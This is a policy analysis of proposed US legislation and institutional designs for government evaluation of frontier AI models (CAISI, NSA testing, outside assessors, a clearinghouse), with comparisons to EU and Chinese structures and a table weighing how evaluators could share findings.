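Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. His bill would end the NSA's dependence on developers' goodwill. But the bill's requirement to share applies to developers, so the NSA would need a separate instruction to send its results to CAISI. The Commerce Department might be able to include that instruction in the rules.

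### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop notes, so an administration can reshape it without changing a law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give it a legal basis and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

The draft of 16 June, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains several rules that would affect sharing:

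- The director must consult the security agencies and take part in White House discussions of AI policy, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- The director may publish the centre's evaluations.
- Nobody may publish information from a developer without its consent, and no American government body may use it to regulate the developer's related activities.
- The centre may share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

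The direct line to the National Security Council could help CAISI keep credit for its findings, because the council would know which ones were CAISI's even if the NSA later worked on them too. However, the draft does not require other agencies to send CAISI their results. Its only clause against duplication concerns other work at NIST, so the overlap with the NSA would remain.

The draft also does little to prevent another halt to CAISI's public reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and the centre would be allowed but not required to publish. The law would expire after five years. Transformer still expects a legal basis to shield the centre from some political influence and help it attract staff.

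The ban on regulatory use should make developers more willing to cooperate, but it might prevent CAISI from passing a warning to an American regulator that could act on it. The ban does not mention foreign governments. If the EU AI Office counted as a "similar" institute, the bill would let CAISI send it information that an American regulator could not use, though nondisclosure terms might forbid the transfer.

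#### Money and support

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's allocation for 2026. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many duties. He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount.

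The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a House rule against authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do its current work "a little bit better".

FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, also told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. MeriTalk reported that four senators from both parties introduced a related bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February. The Software & Information Industry Association supports the bill because it considers NIST especially well placed to develop guidance and assess national security risks (Office of Senator Todd Young,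 *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026).

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the much broader Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, five times as much as H.R. 9363. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer.

Under the draft, CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations", and every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. These organisations would audit compliance with the draft's transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The developer would not have to follow their recommendations.

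The licence could require minimum terms like those in the AEF-1 standard. CAISI could also require auditors to report faults that affect several clients. But CAISI would then be overseeing organisations whose test results it might want to share.

#### Where the proposals stand

A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split the draft up. As of September, 11 bills had passed the Science Committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills not enacted by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

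The main dispute is over state laws. For three years, the draft would override state rules on how companies build AI models. Transformer says most Democrats found this too broad. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Technology companies want one national standard, and their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

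None of these objections concerns a larger CAISI, which may be easier to pass separately.

The draft's safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Trahan is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Ted Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, says he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal law (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

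As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. CAISI is part of the same department, so developers might show it less if a bad result could lead to such an order. H.R. 9363 would address that fear by banning regulatory use of what developers provide, but that ban could prevent the Secretary from using CAISI's most important evidence. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills.

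Lawmakers also have their own jurisdictions to protect. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it could take work from their committees.

### Where to put CAISI

H.R. 9363 would leave CAISI inside NIST for now. The draft allows, but doesn't require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move CAISI elsewhere in the department or make it an agency there. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department because Commerce's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with safety.

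Where CAISI is placed would affect its rivals as well as its own work. In the War Department, CAISI and the NSA would answer to the same Secretary, who could order them to exchange results but could also silence both. Sharing results might be easier in the Energy Department, which doesn't compete for the hacking tests, but CAISI would still need an agreement with the NSA. As a separate agency within Commerce, CAISI would depend less on NIST but would have to defend its own budget.

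### Outside assessors for the NSA's tests

The Federation of American Scientists published its plan for outside assessors on 9 October 2026. Under the plan, federally funded research centres would run the tests that inform the NSA's decision about covered models. The Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reprints the plan with its costs and answers to objections.

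The developer would give its model directly to a research centre, which would test it against the classified benchmark in an isolated environment. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was unclear. The centre would send the report, logs and methods to the Defense Department, and the NSA's director would still decide.

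The plan would create a record outside the office that makes the decision, which an inspector could use to see whether the NSA ignored a finding or was slow to act. The research centres have no stake in whether a model counts as covered, and because their funding depends on the work the Defense Department assigns them, they have less reason to hide a result from a competitor. CAISI is not a named recipient of the reports, so the plan would improve sharing between evaluators only if the Defense Department sent CAISI copies.

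The Federation estimates that the programme would cost $30–75 million in its first year and $20–50 million a year after that, starting with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. It prefers research centres to CAISI partly because CAISI has too little money to test models within 30 days. This reason is weak because the new programme would cost two to five times CAISI's annual allocation, and Congress could give that money to CAISI instead. The Federation's stronger reason is that the order keeps authority with national security agencies, which the research centres already work for.

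Government auditors have criticised such centres for weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and gradual expansion beyond their original tasks. The Federation replies that these are problems of management and cost, not of technical quality. These problems could still matter if a centre tried to expand its role at the expense of other evaluators.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the think tank IAPS, summarises a related proposal to enlarge CAISI itself. This "CAISI+" would need $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have secure computing facilities and send emergency assessments directly to the President and the National Security Council.

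### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists also called for an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. The clearinghouse's stated purpose is to provide accreditation, funding and independence for evaluators, rather than to collect their findings as its name suggests. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on tests by developers or by contractors they choose. This overstates the problem, because CAISI and UK AISI also test models, but it is true of most private evaluation.

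NPR likewise described an unequal relationship in which outside evaluators face conflicts of interest and have no uniform rules. Like a common fund, a clearinghouse could make evaluators less dependent on developers. It could also require them to share methods and serious findings as a condition of accreditation. But a single accreditor could push evaluators towards the same tests, and developers could still refuse access unless a law or contract prevented it.

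### Other structures in the EU and China

National authorities in the EU enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the EU's omnibus law on AI would make the AI Office solely responsible for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for certain regulated products. It would also give the office sole responsibility for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

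Under this partial consolidation, the AI Office could compare a company's model with the company's own products built on it, without having to obtain files from a national authority. National authorities would still oversee other companies' products built on the same model, and would still need the AI Office to tell them about the model's weaknesses. Experience with European bank supervision suggests that such a transfer can make treatment more equal but lose some local knowledge.

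China took a looser approach. In February 2025, several institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the association that year as a coalition of existing organisations that mainly represented China in international discussions and did little testing of its own.

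An association of evaluation bodies gives foreign institutes one point of contact, while its members keep their own staff, budgets and credit for their work. The members therefore keep their reasons to look for problems, but also any reasons to withhold findings from each other. A foreign institute that warns the association cannot be sure the warning will reach the member that needs it.

### The designs compared

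An asterisk in the table marks an entry that rests at least partly on experience or experiments. The other entries rest on argument or invented examples. The marked entries mostly draw on evidence from outside AI or from organisations' own accounts.

| Design | Effort to search | Sharing between evaluators | Independence of tests | Secrecy | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
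| Full merger | Falls if teams lose much of their credit | Easier, but teams may still compete* | Declines as methods converge | One set of rules, though clearances still apply | High, because one head controls every report |
| Lead agency | Others may do less if the lead gets the credit | Better towards the lead than back from it | Largely kept | The lead can impose its own restrictions | High if superiors can replace or silence the lead* |
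| Clearinghouse for findings | Kept if it names the finders | Works for some findings* | Kept if bodies test before they exchange | A central store attracts spies | Depends on who runs it; bodies keep their own routes to officials |
| Duty to share, credit unprotected | Falls if the duty is strictly enforced | Weak without penalties* | Kept if bodies test before they exchange | Needs exceptions for classified and dangerous material | Officials can rescind it* |
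| Duty to share, credit protected | Kept | Good if officials honour the credit | Kept if bodies test before they exchange | The register itself needs protection | Officials can ignore the register |
| Joint teams | Members may rely on one another | Good for joint work*, uncertain for the rest | Lower, because members use the same methods | All members need suitable clearance | Superiors can withdraw their staff |
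| Mutual acceptance | Falls, because fewer bodies repeat a test | Limited to what the recipient needs in order to trust a result | Lost where no second test takes place | Less raw material has to move | Pressure on one evaluator affects all who rely on it |
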